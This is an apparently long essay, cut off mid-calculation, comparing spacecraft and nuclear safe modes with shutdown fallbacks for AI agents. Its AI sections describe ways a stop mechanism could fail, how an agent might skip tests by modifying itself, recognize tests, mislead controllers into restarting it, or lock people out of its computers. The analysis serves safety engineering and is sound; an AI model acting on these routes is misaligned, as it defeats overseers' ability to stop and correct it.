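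When the star tracker recovered, its readings differed from the software's calculation by more than one degree. The software was programmed to reject such readings as errors, so it kept rejecting the correct ones. It calculated that Hitomi was turning when the satellite was stationary, and used the wheels to counter the supposed movement. This set Hitomi turning about once every 16.6 hours.

A Sun sensor could have exposed the mistake, but the fault monitor used the software's own estimate of the Sun's direction. The designers had left the sensor out of the monitor because its accurate range was narrower than the satellite's normal range of angles, and they did not want needless safe modes to interrupt observations. They expected controllers to notice a long run of rejected star-tracker readings, but nobody had explained the procedure adequately. Data from three passes over ground stations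 showed the wrong orientation, but controllers took no special action.

Meanwhile, the wheels were accumulating angular momentum because the magnetic rods that should have removed it could not work properly in the wrong orientation. Shortly after 10 a.m. Japanese time, the wheels reached their limit and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Entering safe mode was the right response. The thrusters should have stopped the rotation, turned the panels to the Sun and left Hitomi spinning slowly while it waited for commands.

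JAXA gives a simplified example of the effect of the minus signs. To turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should each fire for 100 units of time. The wrong settings gave −100 for both and zero for thrusters 1 and 3. A fuel-saving step then subtracted the lowest value from all four, leaving zero for thrusters 2 and 4 and 100 for thrusters 1 and 3. That combination turns the satellite in the positive direction, so an attempt to stop a positive rotation sped it up.

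JAXA estimates that Hitomi broke up at about 10:37. Its structural analysis suggests that in this kind of spin the boom would fail at roughly 125 degrees per second and the panels at roughly 150. Both speeds are more than 20,000 times that of the rotation the safe mode was supposed to stop.

TRW reused another satellite's safe mode design for Lewis without adequately testing the differences. JAXA updated Hitomi's safe mode for a planned change to the spacecraft and introduced an error in the update. In both cases, engineers had evidence that a safe mode worked in one spacecraft configuration and relied on that evidence for another. Routine operation could not correct these errors because a safe mode gets little use until the spacecraft is already in trouble.

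After the loss of Hitomi, JAXA required that when controllers rewrite a satellite's control settings in orbit, they normally use only settings verified before launch. They must test any other settings on a simulator or an equivalent before sending them. The rule allows the hardware to change but requires a new test whenever a change could affect how the safe mode works.

### What corresponds to hardware in an AI agent

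For an AI agent, the counterpart of a spacecraft's body is everything that determines what the agent can do and how it responds, including its weights, the surrounding code, its tools and permissions, its computing power and the number of copies running. Suppose an agent has a simple fallback program that tells it to finish its current step and stop, then ends its process and alerts a person. The table lists hypothetical changes that could stop this fallback from working even though its own code stays the same.

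| What changes | Example | Why the fallback may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer installs a newer model | The new model interprets "finish your current step" as permission to complete the whole task |
| Surrounding code | Commands now run in a separate program | Ending the agent's process leaves that program running |
| Tools | The agent can schedule future jobs | The jobs start after the agent has stopped |
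| Permissions | The agent can move money between accounts | Stopping halfway leaves a payment incomplete |
| Computing power | The agent works ten times as fast | It does ten times as much before a person responds |
| Number of copies | One agent becomes fifty | The program stops only the copy it knows about |

Small changes can add up before a person responds. An agent that takes one action per second takes 600 in the ten minutes a person might need to respond. Fifty copies working ten times as fast take 300,000. A response time that was safe for the first agent could be too slow for the fifty copies, even if every copy stops correctly when told to.

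Of these changes, new weights are probably the least likely to go untested, because a developer knows when it releases a new model. But the businesses and individuals who use an agent can add tools, grant permissions and start more copies long after the developer has finished testing. The developer may not know about these changes, and the users may not know what the fallback depends on. JAXA and its contractor had a similar problem, because neither made sure that the other checked the new settings.

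Even new weights can reach a product whose maker did not plan the change. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. An update to one family can therefore affect many products at once. The products also change quickly. The index reports that 24 of the 30 were released or gained major new abilities to act on their own in 2024 and 2025.

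Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The survey covers information available up to the end of 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Companies may test more than they publish, so these figures don't show how often anyone retests a fallback. But for most of these agents, customers had no published test to compare with their own setup.

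### Software is easier to test again

AI developers have a large advantage over spacecraft engineers when testing a fallback. They can save an exact version of an agent's weights and code, test the fallback on a copy, and restore the old version if the new one fails. They can repeat the test thousands of times on the same software they will use. The team that rescued TOMS had about ten days to prepare and simulated the recovery from four starting positions before trying it on their only satellite.

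Developers could therefore adopt a stricter version of JAXA's rule and deploy a changed agent only after its fallback has passed a test in the new configuration. This would largely make up for the lack of fixed hardware if only the developers can change the agent.

Easy tests help only if people run them and include the right conditions. TRW could have added unequal thrusters to its simulation before launch, and Hitomi's contractor already had a suitable simulator. AI is also hard to test because it can have so many configurations. An agent with 20 optional tools has more than a million combinations of tools, before counting differences in permissions or the number of copies. Developers can limit which combinations they allow, or design a fallback that depends on fewer parts of the agent.

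Robertson and colleagues similarly recommend that spacecraft use wheels instead of thrusters to reach the safe orientation where possible, because wheels limit how much spin a faulty safe mode can add. A comparable fallback for an AI agent would use outside controls to cut off its network access and revoke its passwords. This would depend much less on how the model responds to an order to stop, but it would reach only the computers and accounts that the operators knew about.

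Restoring an earlier version brings back the agent's old weights and code, but it doesn't recall an email, reverse a payment or stop a copy on another company's computer. Customers who rent a model can go back to an older version only while its developer still offers it.

Self-modification is the hardest case for this rule, and researchers have measured safeguards weakening after agents changed themselves. An agent that can put a change into service by itself can skip the test, whether or not it has a reason to. People would need to control the step that puts a change into service, and the agent must not be able to alter that control.

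## Viking 1 and SOHO: recovery that depended on the ground

After a spacecraft enters safe mode, people diagnose the fault, someone with authority decides how to respond, and controllers send commands that may rewrite part of the software. The New Horizons team did all of this well. On two other missions, mistakes on the ground cut off contact with a working spacecraft. NASA permanently lost contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982. Contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, was lost in 1998, but the spacecraft was back in operation three months later.

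### Viking 1's overwritten antenna data

Viking 1 landed in July 1976 for a 90-day mission. Six years later it was still photographing its surroundings, recording the weather and sending the results to Earth about once a week. NASA hoped to keep it running until 1994.

But one of the lander's two radio receivers had failed. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains that the other receiver worked only through the main antenna, which had to point at Earth. A program in the lander's computer moved the antenna to follow Earth across the Martian sky. The lander needed the data in that program both to receive commands and to reply.

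The lander's batteries were also wearing out. Outside experts advised discharging them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. On November 19, 1982, a station in Australia sent commands to make the change but never received the expected reply.

Controllers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch, so they tried to close the switch and charge the batteries. A week after the upload, they discovered that the new battery data had overwritten the antenna's pointing data. The antenna was presumably still moving on schedule, but it would now point at Earth only by chance.

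NASA had added a fallback to the lander ten months earlier in case its last receiver failed. After about two months without a command, the lander would switch on its transmitter by itself. These transmissions were due in early 1983, but nobody detected one. The fallback used the same antenna as the ordinary link, so the bad pointing data could disable both.

Further mistakes slowed the rescue. In December, controllers found that several transmissions had lacked a required sequence of 256 bits, which made the commands in them useless. Later plans called for at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, but operators needed two minutes to load and check each one by hand, so engineers wrote software to do it. The team also used the misplaced battery data to work out where the antenna was pointing, and calculated that a powerful transmitter could reach it from the side with a signal at least ten times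 as strong as necessary. NASA gave up the rescue in March 1983.

Nobody established why those commands failed. The antenna might have stuck, or the computer might have shut down for lack of power. The overwritten data explains the first silence well, but the calculation suggests that something else went wrong too. Controllers could not find out what, because they needed the lost link to diagnose the fault as well as to repair it.

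### SOHO's false alarm

SOHO circles a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, in the direction of the Sun. The European Space Agency (ESA) owned the spacecraft, and NASA operated it through a contractor. SOHO's safe mode used thrusters to keep the solar panels facing the Sun, and engineers had designed it to last at least 48 hours. The mode ran on separate, hardwired electronics, so a software error could not rewrite it. But it needed a spinning gyro, which a command from the ground could stop.

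Three gyros measured SOHO's roll, its rotation about the line to the Sun. Safe mode used gyro A, a fault monitor used gyro B to detect excessive roll, and the main control computer used gyro C. Because gyros wear out, the contractor's team changed a command sequence in February 1997 so that it could stop gyro A between uses. Any sequence that stopped gyro A also had to enable a function that would restart it in safe mode. The person who made the change did not know the system well enough and left that step out.

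The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) found that the team kept the sequence's old name and told neither ESA nor the manufacturer about the change. A list of sequence names would not have shown it. SOHO had already recovered from safe mode four times, but those recoveries were no evidence that the new option worked, because controllers first used it on June 24, 1998, according to NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* (2013).

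That day, an error in another sequence left gyro B showing 20 times the actual roll. This false reading triggered safe mode at 7:16 p.m. US Eastern time. Controllers corrected gyro B but did not notice that gyro A had stopped. They started the recovery about two hours later and handed control to the main computer, which was now using gyro A.

A spinning gyro of this kind gives a small reading even when the spacecraft is not rolling, and the computer subtracts this known error. Gyro A was not spinning and read exactly zero, so the subtraction produced a false roll reading of 2.8 millionths of a radian per second. Over 15 minutes this added up to about 0.15 degrees, and the computer fired the thrusters to correct it. The thrusters made SOHO roll, but gyro A still read zero, so the computer kept firing them. Within a minute, gyro B detected the roll and triggered safe mode again, at 10:35 p.m.

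Controllers now had one gyro that showed no roll and another, gyro B, that showed a changing roll. They decided that gyro B was broken and switched it off, but it was right, and it was the only protection against excessive roll. When they tried the recovery again, the spacecraft rolled faster and faster until it was pointing more than five degrees away from the Sun. This triggered safe mode a third time, at 12:38 a.m., but safe mode could not control such a fast spin without a working gyro. Controllers lost contact with SOHO five minutes later.

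### Five hours without the right check

According to the NASA/ESA board, nothing on the spacecraft had malfunctioned. Controllers could have prevented the loss at any time in those five hours by checking whether gyro A was spinning, as their written procedure required. SOHO had saved its last three sets of readings before each safe mode. These would have revealed the stopped gyro, but the control room had no convenient way to display them. That problem had been reported in 1994 and was still not fixed.

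The controllers had enough data for a correct diagnosis but trusted the wrong instrument. Vandenbussche (1999), in *SOHO's Recovery*, notes that they expected gyro A to read zero in safe mode. The thruster firings and the Sun sensors contradicted that reading, but nobody made the comparison.

The decision to switch off gyro B was also made without the formal review by senior managers and engineers that standard procedure required before anyone declared a key component dead. The manufacturer's engineer and a manager from the operations team decided by themselves. ESA was responsible for the spacecraft's safety but usually had only one manager and one of the manufacturer's engineers on site. The NASA official in charge of technical direction spent less than 10 percent of the working week on SOHO and had started three weeks earlier.

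The team was also hurrying to keep to a schedule that ran to June 29 with no spare time. It began the second recovery 46 minutes after the second safe mode, although the panels still faced the Sun and were producing enough power. By contrast, the New Horizons team waited almost 14 hours after losing its spacecraft's signal before sending the first recovery commands, even with Pluto only ten days away. SOHO's controllers had taken a similar shortcut in March 1998, which caused an extra safe mode but no lasting damage, and the board thought that experience had made them overconfident.

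### Why SOHO came back

SOHO was spinning about once a minute, with its panels nearly edge-on to the Sun and its fuel freezing. But its spin axis kept pointing in the same direction in space as the spacecraft traveled around the Sun with Earth, so the angle of the sunlight changed by about one degree a day. Engineers calculated that after roughly 90 days the panels would face the Sun for half of each turn, and that SOHO would stay near its usual orbit until mid-November.

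On July 23, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico bounced a radar signal off SOHO, which confirmed the spacecraft's position and spin. Controllers kept sending commands for at least 12 hours a day. On August 3, ground stations picked up signal bursts lasting 2 to 10 seconds. SOHO had antennas on opposite sides, and one happened to face Earth.

The next problem was power. The batteries were so low that a charger would not stay on, and controllers had to repeat the command for ten hours before they received any readings. Sending readings took 105 watts, but the batteries could charge only if total consumption stayed below 67 watts, so SOHO could not transmit most of the time. About a quarter of the fuel had frozen, and thawing the tank took 275 hours of heating. To save power, engineers changed the onboard software so that the heaters ran only when the panels were in sunlight.

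On September 16, the team slowed the spin and triggered safe mode, without roll control, to turn SOHO toward the Sun. The spacecraft returned to normal operation on September 25, and all 12 scientific instruments still worked. Two gyros had failed, and when the last one failed in December, engineers wrote software that could fly SOHO without gyros.

SOHO's controllers had disturbed its orientation and power supply, but its receivers, antennas and software remained usable, and its predictable motion then brought sunlight back to its solar panels. Only a command from Earth could restore Viking's overwritten data, and that command had to arrive through the antenna that relied on the data for pointing.

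The missions differed in other ways too. More than 160 people worked on SOHO's investigation and recovery, while Viking had a small team, old batteries and a single receiver. But designers can act on the difference in the links. The link that carries corrections should depend as little as possible on anything those corrections can change. New Horizons, for example, can carry out a few critical commands without its main computer.

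### Yudkowsky's argument from space probes

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses Viking 1 as a warning about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more intelligent than people. NASA could not send a technician to Mars, so it built a lander that could receive software updates. The update link made mistakes easier to correct, but the lander was still out of reach. Yudkowsky compares the link to an airplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. When a mistake disabled the link itself, NASA was no better off than if the lander had never had one.

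Yudkowsky's second example is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes for 11 months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the physics and could test the parts, but no test on Earth reproduced the whole flight.

In the case of AI, the argument is that people can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone if something goes wrong. A method for controlling superintelligence therefore has to work under conditions that nobody could safely test beforehand, and if it fails badly enough, nobody will be left to try again. An AI may also behave differently because it recognizes that conditions have changed. Watching someone handle ten dollars is a poor test of whether they can be trusted with a billion,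 because a clever thief will wait for the larger sum.

Yudkowsky accepts that people will learn from weaker AIs and that many mistakes along the way will be recoverable, but he claims that the project as a whole allows no second attempt. In 1940, France could survive losing individual battles, but after losing the country it could not go back and build better fortifications. He considers the hope that several superintelligences would restrain one another doomed, because the AIs could gain more from a deal among themselves than from sparing humanity. He adds that this plan would not provide a second attempt if it failed.

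The loss of Viking 1 is good evidence that an update can make further updates impossible. (Yudkowsky writes that the antenna pointed at an orbiter, but NASA had switched off the last Viking orbiter in 1980 and the lander communicated directly with Earth. The argument does not depend on this detail.) The loss is much weaker evidence about how often such failures happen. Viking had been operating for six years before the fatal update, and SOHO survived several serious mistakes in one night. NASA could also build more probes, so the claim that superintelligence allows no retry needs separate support, namely reasons to think that such an AI would be able and inclined to stop people from correcting it.

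### How much can weaker systems teach?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend), had already criticized Yudkowsky's earlier writing on this subject. He said Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected trial and error to teach researchers a lot. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, likewise points out that people can learn from any failure humanity survives. For instance, they might catch an AI attempting to take over and study it.

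In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the dispute is over whether people will learn enough. One compared the critics to someone who, when asked whether a painter will sell enough pictures to pay the rent, answers that selling pictures brings in money.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whose earlier criticism was also under discussion, then took a position consistent with both points. He said that each new level of AI capability brings some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially change that probability. Weaker AIs can serve as test subjects, help with safety research and help make the world harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the later ones. Marks called the disagreement with Yudkowsky quantitative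 and said the essay had not changed his view.

Measuring how much experience transfers may not settle the question, because a single important difference can cause a failure. For example, TRW's experience with the TOMS satellite applied to most of Lewis's safe mode, but not to the axis that Lewis pointed at the Sun. Another participant in the discussion described this as a disagreement about thresholds. Yudkowsky's side expects a single relevant difference to be fatal, while optimists expect either fewer such differences or more tolerance for them.

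Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated being a "first" try as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was very different from anything before it, whereas the eleventh flight of an identical capsule is hardly a first at all. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries with AI, because each generation of systems will help build the next. If the tries fail independently with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

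1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If two tries each have a one-third chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 percent. One-third is Kokotajlo's rough guess for a single try, before he adds the effects of competition between companies and poor understanding of how AI works. If experience with weaker systems halved each risk to one-sixth, the total would be 1 − (5/6)² = 11/36, or about 31 percent. The total would also be lower if the tries tended to fail together. A disagreement about the size of each risk can therefore determine whether disaster is more likely than not.

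Kokotajlo also suggested that realistic tests can give people some experience before the first real try, and that monitoring and redundancy can make a failure less critical. A reliable safe mode would also make a failure less critical, because people could stop a failing AI and try again. But they would be using that safe mode against a superintelligence for the first time. Testing the safe mode would be harder than testing a car, because a car cannot tell a crash-test dummy from a passenger, while an AI might recognize the test.

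### What weakens when the system is more capable than its controllers

Speed alone does not make human control useless. Delay is dangerous when the system keeps acting in the meantime, but the long signal delay to New Horizons did no harm because the probe was waiting. SOHO's computer took less than a minute to spin the spacecraft fast enough to trigger safe mode, so only an automatic monitor could respond in time. A very fast AI would also need automatic monitors to respond first. The people in charge could still take as long as they liked over the restart, provided that the AI had actually stopped and nobody rushed them.

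Controllers' ability to diagnose a fault is harder to preserve when the system knows more than they do. SOHO's controllers misread a stopped gyro and switched off the monitor that was working correctly, even though the spacecraft had no reason to mislead them. The case is a problem for the view that a machine should always defer to people. A capable AI might give the best available explanation of its own fault, but its controllers might be unable to check it. If restarting served the AI's goal, it would also have a reason to give whatever explanation got it restarted.

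Evidence from outside the system would help. The Arecibo radar could locate SOHO without a transmission from the spacecraft. Similarly, records of network traffic and file changes, kept on computers that an AI cannot access, could show some of what it had done, though they would be less useful for finding out why.

An AI that can influence people threatens their authority over it. SOHO's controllers made a bad decision under pressure from its observing schedule, even though no one was trying to manipulate them. An AI that talks to its controllers could tell them that a working monitor is broken, or give them an urgent reason to restart. Requiring approval from people who have had no contact with the AI would make such manipulation harder, but SOHO's controllers ignored a rule that called for outside review.

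AI developers are less likely than spacecraft controllers to lose the ability to rewrite their system, because they can restore a saved copy without the AI's help. This advantage lasts only while they control the computers the AI runs on. An AI that could change who has access to those computers might lock them out on purpose, or by accident, much as Viking's battery update cut off NASA. Losing the ability to rewrite the system would be worse than a wrong diagnosis or a bad decision. SOHO's controllers made both mistakes, but engineers could still save the spacecraft because it could still receive commands.

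## Fukushima Daiichi: a shutdown that still needed power

SOHO drifted for weeks with almost no power and part of its fuel frozen, then returned to service. A nuclear reactor cannot safely go that long without power. On March 11, 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a power station on Japan's Pacific coast, shut down as designed after an earthquake. Within an hour, a tsunami had knocked out the electricity their cooling relied on, and over the next few days all three cores melted. The accident tests the first assumption behind safe modes, that the system has a known, minimal safe state to enter.

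### Why a stopped reactor stays hot

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron and splits releases two or three more neutrons, and in steady operation one of these, on average, splits another nucleus. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them among the fuel leaves too few to keep the chain reaction going. The reaction takes a few minutes to die out because some fragments of the split nuclei release neutrons late. In an example from *Lecture 17 notes*, from a Brigham Young University course, fission power drops to about 6 percent of its initial level almost at once and to about 2 percent after 100 seconds.

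The fragments, called fission products, also produce heat, and the rods have no effect on it. A uranium nucleus has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, while stable nuclei of roughly the fragments' size have 1.3 or 1.4 (Yoshida, 2021, *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*). The fragments therefore start with too many neutrons. They turn the excess into protons one at a time through radioactive decay, and each step gives off energy as what is called decay heat.

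About 800 kinds of nucleus contribute to decay heat, each decaying at its own rate, and operators cannot speed up or stop the decay. Some short-lived nuclei remain important for months. Praseodymium-144 has a half-life of only 17 minutes, but cerium-144, which decays much more slowly, keeps producing more of it. Yoshida calculated that praseodymium-144 would be the largest single source of fission-product heat at Fukushima 140 days after the shutdown.

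The BYU notes give a standard approximation for decay heat:

*P*/*P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)].

Here *P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, *P* is the decay heat, *t* is the time since shutdown, and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. Hokkaido University (2025) compared the formula with a detailed calculation that tracked 1,300 fission products and found that the two agreed well.

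The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), gives Unit 1's thermal power before the earthquake as 1,380 megawatts. Suppose that the reactor had been running for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. (The exact period makes little difference at first.) One hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600, so

*P* = 1,380 × 0.066 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 15 megawatts.

| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Share of full power |
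|---|---|---|
| One minute | 37 MW | 2.7% |
| One hour | 15 MW | 1.1% |
| One day | 6.5 MW | 0.5% |

One percent of full power is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of cold water an hour. The heat declines more and more slowly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decay heat in Fukushima reactors*, the heat after two months would still be about 30 percent of what it was when the fuel melted.

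### The rods worked and the cooling failed

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m., when three of the plant's six reactors were running. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered the insertion of their control rods. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) confirms that this stopped the chain reaction in all three. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and emergency diesel generators started automatically. So far the plant had responded as designed.

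Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in tanks of cold water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours. The system cooled the reactor so quickly that operators kept stopping and restarting it to avoid damaging the steel reactor vessel. In Units 2 and 3, reactor steam drove a small turbine that pumped water into the vessel.

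The seawall could hold back a tsunami of 5.5 meters. The first wave, about 40 minutes after the earthquake, was lower. The second came ten minutes later and reached 14 to 15 meters. It wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the diesel generators and flooded much of the electrical equipment. Two air-cooled generators seemed undamaged but couldn't supply power because the switchgear that connected them to the plant was in a flooded basement. Of 13 generators, only one, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries within about 15 minutes, so the operators could no longer read the pressure or water level in either reactor. They had no written procedure for losing both the generators and the batteries.

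At Unit 1, the wave arrived just after the operators had closed a valve to pause the condenser. Two and a half hours later, a few indicator lamps came back on and showed that the valve was closed. The operators tried to open it, but the condenser still did not work. Other valves in the same loop had probably closed too, because they were designed to close if their control power failed. Closing is the safe response when a pipe is leaking radioactive steam, but here it blocked the cooling.

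Fire engines could pump water into the reactor only if its pressure was below about 8 bar, but the pressure was near 70 bar. The valves that could have lowered it needed electricity and compressed air. The IAEA estimates that the core was damaged four to five hours after the tsunami, and that molten fuel broke through the bottom of the vessel two to three hours after that. The first truck with a mobile power supply reached the plant at around 10 p.m., after the damage had begun.

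Firefighting crews first got water into Unit 1 at 4 a.m., using a truck that carried one tonne and had to keep returning to a tank to refill. By the formula above, the fuel was then producing almost 8 megawatts, enough to boil away a truckload in about six minutes. By 3:30 that afternoon workers had connected a temporary power supply and a line for seawater. At 3:36 hydrogen exploded in the reactor building and damaged both before anyone could use them. The hydrogen had formed when the overheated fuel's metal casing reacted with water.

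The other two reactors lasted longer. Unit 2's steam-driven pump was meant to run for at least four hours and ran for about 68, without battery power or anyone controlling it. The core began to melt about eight hours after the pump stopped. Unit 3 had battery power for about two days. Its operators feared that a backup pump would break and leak radioactive steam, so they shut it down, expecting to switch to a fire pump. They then could not open the valves to lower the reactor's pressure, and eventually collected batteries from cars to open them. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes because of the radioactive releases.

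### Stopped but not safe

The IAEA lists three things a nuclear plant must do to be safe: control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel, and confine the radioactive material. Shutting down the reactor achieves only the first. All six reactors at Fukushima kept the chain reaction under control, but Units 1 to 3 lost both cooling and confinement. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States also involved a loss of cooling, but the containment held. Of the three accidents, only Chernobyl, in 1986, began with a failure to control the chain reaction.

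Unit 5 is perhaps the clearest example, because it was already shut down for maintenance when the earthquake struck, yet it still heated up. About ten hours after the plant lost power, the pressure in the reactor was high enough to open a relief valve. Workers saved Unit 5 by connecting it to Unit 6's surviving generator. The pools of used fuel also needed cooling, and on March 17 helicopters dropped seawater on the one at Unit 3.

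A safe state is passive if it persists with the power off and nobody there, and actively maintained if it needs a continuing supply of power, water, control or some other necessity. For example, compressed air can hold open a valve on a furnace's fuel line. If the air supply fails, a spring shuts the valve and the flame goes out, leaving the furnace in a passive safe state. The safe state of the reactors at Fukushima was actively maintained, and they did not stay in it after losing power.

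Even a spring makes a valve safe only against particular dangers. The spring should close a valve on a fuel line, but it may need to open one on an emergency cooling line. The valves on Unit 1's condenser suited a leak rather than a blackout, and designers had to choose between the two before knowing which would happen.

IEC's industrial standard separates safety functions that act on demand from those that must work continuously, as Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* explains. The control rods act on demand, within seconds, while the cooling afterward has to work continuously for months or years. Testing only the rods would have revealed no problem with Fukushima's shutdown.

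### Passive cooling with a time limit

Newer reactors rely less on electricity. The emergency cooling in Westinghouse's AP1000 uses gravity, stored energy and the tendency of warm fluids to rise, with no pumps. Heat from the core boils water in a tank inside the steel containment vessel. The steam condenses on the vessel's wall and runs back into the tank, while air and evaporating water carry heat away from the outside of the vessel. *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of the design, notes that the air-operated safety valves "fail safe on loss of air".

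The cooling must work for at least 72 hours without operators, outside power or diesel generators. After that, the plant may need small generators to run its instruments, a pump to refill the water tanks, and fans for the control room. The NRC staff required this equipment and its supplies to be kept on site and protected against earthquakes and other natural hazards. A plant's safety case can assume outside deliveries, such as diesel fuel, only after seven days.

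Westinghouse's *AP1000 station blackout* describes a cooling cycle that "continues indefinitely". In 2014, after a design change raised questions about how much of the condensed water returned to the tank, NRC staff asked what "indefinite" meant. In *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions*, Waters (2014) forwarded, for the power company Duke Energy, a draft reply that proposed stating a required period of 72 hours. From a preliminary reading of the calculations, the staff thought the system could probably last substantially longer.

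The 72 hours is a minimum that the designers have to demonstrate under pessimistic assumptions, while "indefinitely" applies to a cycle that keeps its water. An emergency plan should use the 72-hour figure. Three days is still a great improvement on Unit 1, which lost its fuel in an evening. According to the draft reply, the parts supporting the AP1000's main emergency heat exchanger also move to their safe positions when all power is lost. Unit 1's condenser ran on gravity too, but its valves did not move to their safe positions when the power failed.

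Passive cooling has its own weaknesses. Gravity and density differences push much more weakly than a pump, so a valve that a pump would force open might stick. The NRC also pointed to limited experience operating such systems. Tests and design changes reduced these uncertainties but did not remove them, which is one reason the AP1000 also has ordinary powered cooling.

### What, for how long, and from whom

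Anyone who claims that a system has a safe state should be able to say what must keep working, for how long, and who supplies it.

| Claimed safe state | What must keep working | For how long | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace with a spring-closed fuel valve | The spring and the valve's seal | Until people isolate the fuel line | Energy stored in the spring |
| Solar-powered probe in safe mode | Orientation, temperature control and the radio receiver | Typically 14 days | Sunlight and onboard equipment, then controllers |
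| Fukushima Unit 1 after shutdown | Cooling water, open valves and instruments | Months or years | Condenser tanks and batteries for about eight hours, then generators, the grid or plant staff |
| AP1000 after shutdown | Circulation of water and air | Months or years | Natural forces for 72 hours, on-site equipment until day seven, then outside suppliers as well |

The first answer has to include whatever the supplies depend on. Fukushima's air-cooled generators needed switchgear in a basement that flooded, and a list naming only the generators would have omitted it. The wave caused a common-cause failure by disabling the generators, batteries and seawater pumps together.

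Backup supplies need to last until replacements arrive. Fukushima Daiichi was designed to cope for eight hours without grid or generator power, but Units 1 and 2 did not get outside power back for nine days.

The third answer fails if the same event can stop the supplier. The earthquake and tsunami that disabled the plant also damaged infrastructure across the region, which delayed help. Between 2007 and 2009, one of TEPCO's trial calculations produced a tsunami of around 15 meters at the site, but the company took no interim precautions while it waited for experts to review the method.

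These questions also apply to a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and to an AI agent that people switch off while others depend on its work. In both cases, the list of what must keep working has to cover the surroundings as well as the machine.

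## The Triton attack: a plant's safety system that could be rewritten

In 2017, intruders reached the computers that shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency, and installed software intended to stop those computers from working. Security researchers call the software Triton. Unlike the tsunami that disabled generators, batteries and pumps together at Fukushima, this attack was deliberate. It tests two of the assumptions behind safe modes: that nobody can rewrite the fault monitors, and that the environment is not adversarial.

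### Sensors, logic and valves

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows close to their targets. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip.

Lundteigen's *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026), lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the example of pressure in a tank. A dedicated sensor sends its readings to a logic solver, usually an industrial computer. When the pressure passes a first limit, an alarm warns the operators. If it passes a second, higher limit, the logic solver switches off the signal to a small electric valve, and the main shutdown valve closes. Shutdown is often triggered by the loss of a signal, so a cut wire can have the same effect.

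The main valve typically has a spring that closes it if the power fails. A sensor that detects a fault in itself can send a reading outside the valid range, so that the logic solver disregards it. These precautions can also cause false trips, in which a minor fault stops a healthy plant. False trips cost money and can be dangerous, since some chemical processes are safe to stop only after a reaction has finished.

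Voting reduces false trips. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the plant trips when any two of three sensors indicate a dangerous pressure, so a single broken sensor cannot stop a healthy plant or prevent a necessary shutdown.

The safety system also has to be independent enough that a fault in the control system cannot disable it. Full independence requires separate sensors, logic and valves. Norway's petroleum rules go further and require two independent levels of protection for process equipment. The second is usually a mechanical relief valve, which the pressure pushes open. Operators in the control room must also be able to make the facility safe by hand without relying on any programmable part of the emergency shutdown system.

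In practice, independence is only partial. Two safety systems may share a shutdown valve if each has its own electric valve to operate it. Within one safety system, all the functions share a logic solver, so they can fail together. Lundteigen considers this generally acceptable because the functions respond to different emergencies, which are unlikely to happen at the same time.

### How often the protection fails

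Engineers rate a safety function by its probability of failure on demand. A demand is an event that requires the function to act, such as dangerously high pressure. The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected. For example, a shutdown valve may be stuck open for months without anyone noticing, because it is supposed to be open during normal operation. Engineers therefore test the equipment at regular intervals.

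Call the rate of these failures λ and the time between tests τ. Suppose that one channel, meaning a complete chain from sensor to valve, has one such failure per million hours and that engineers test it once a year. Then τ is 8,760 hours and λτ is 0.00876. The channel works immediately after a test. The probability that it has failed by a later time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This probability rises in an almost straight line from zero to λτ, so its average is half the final value:

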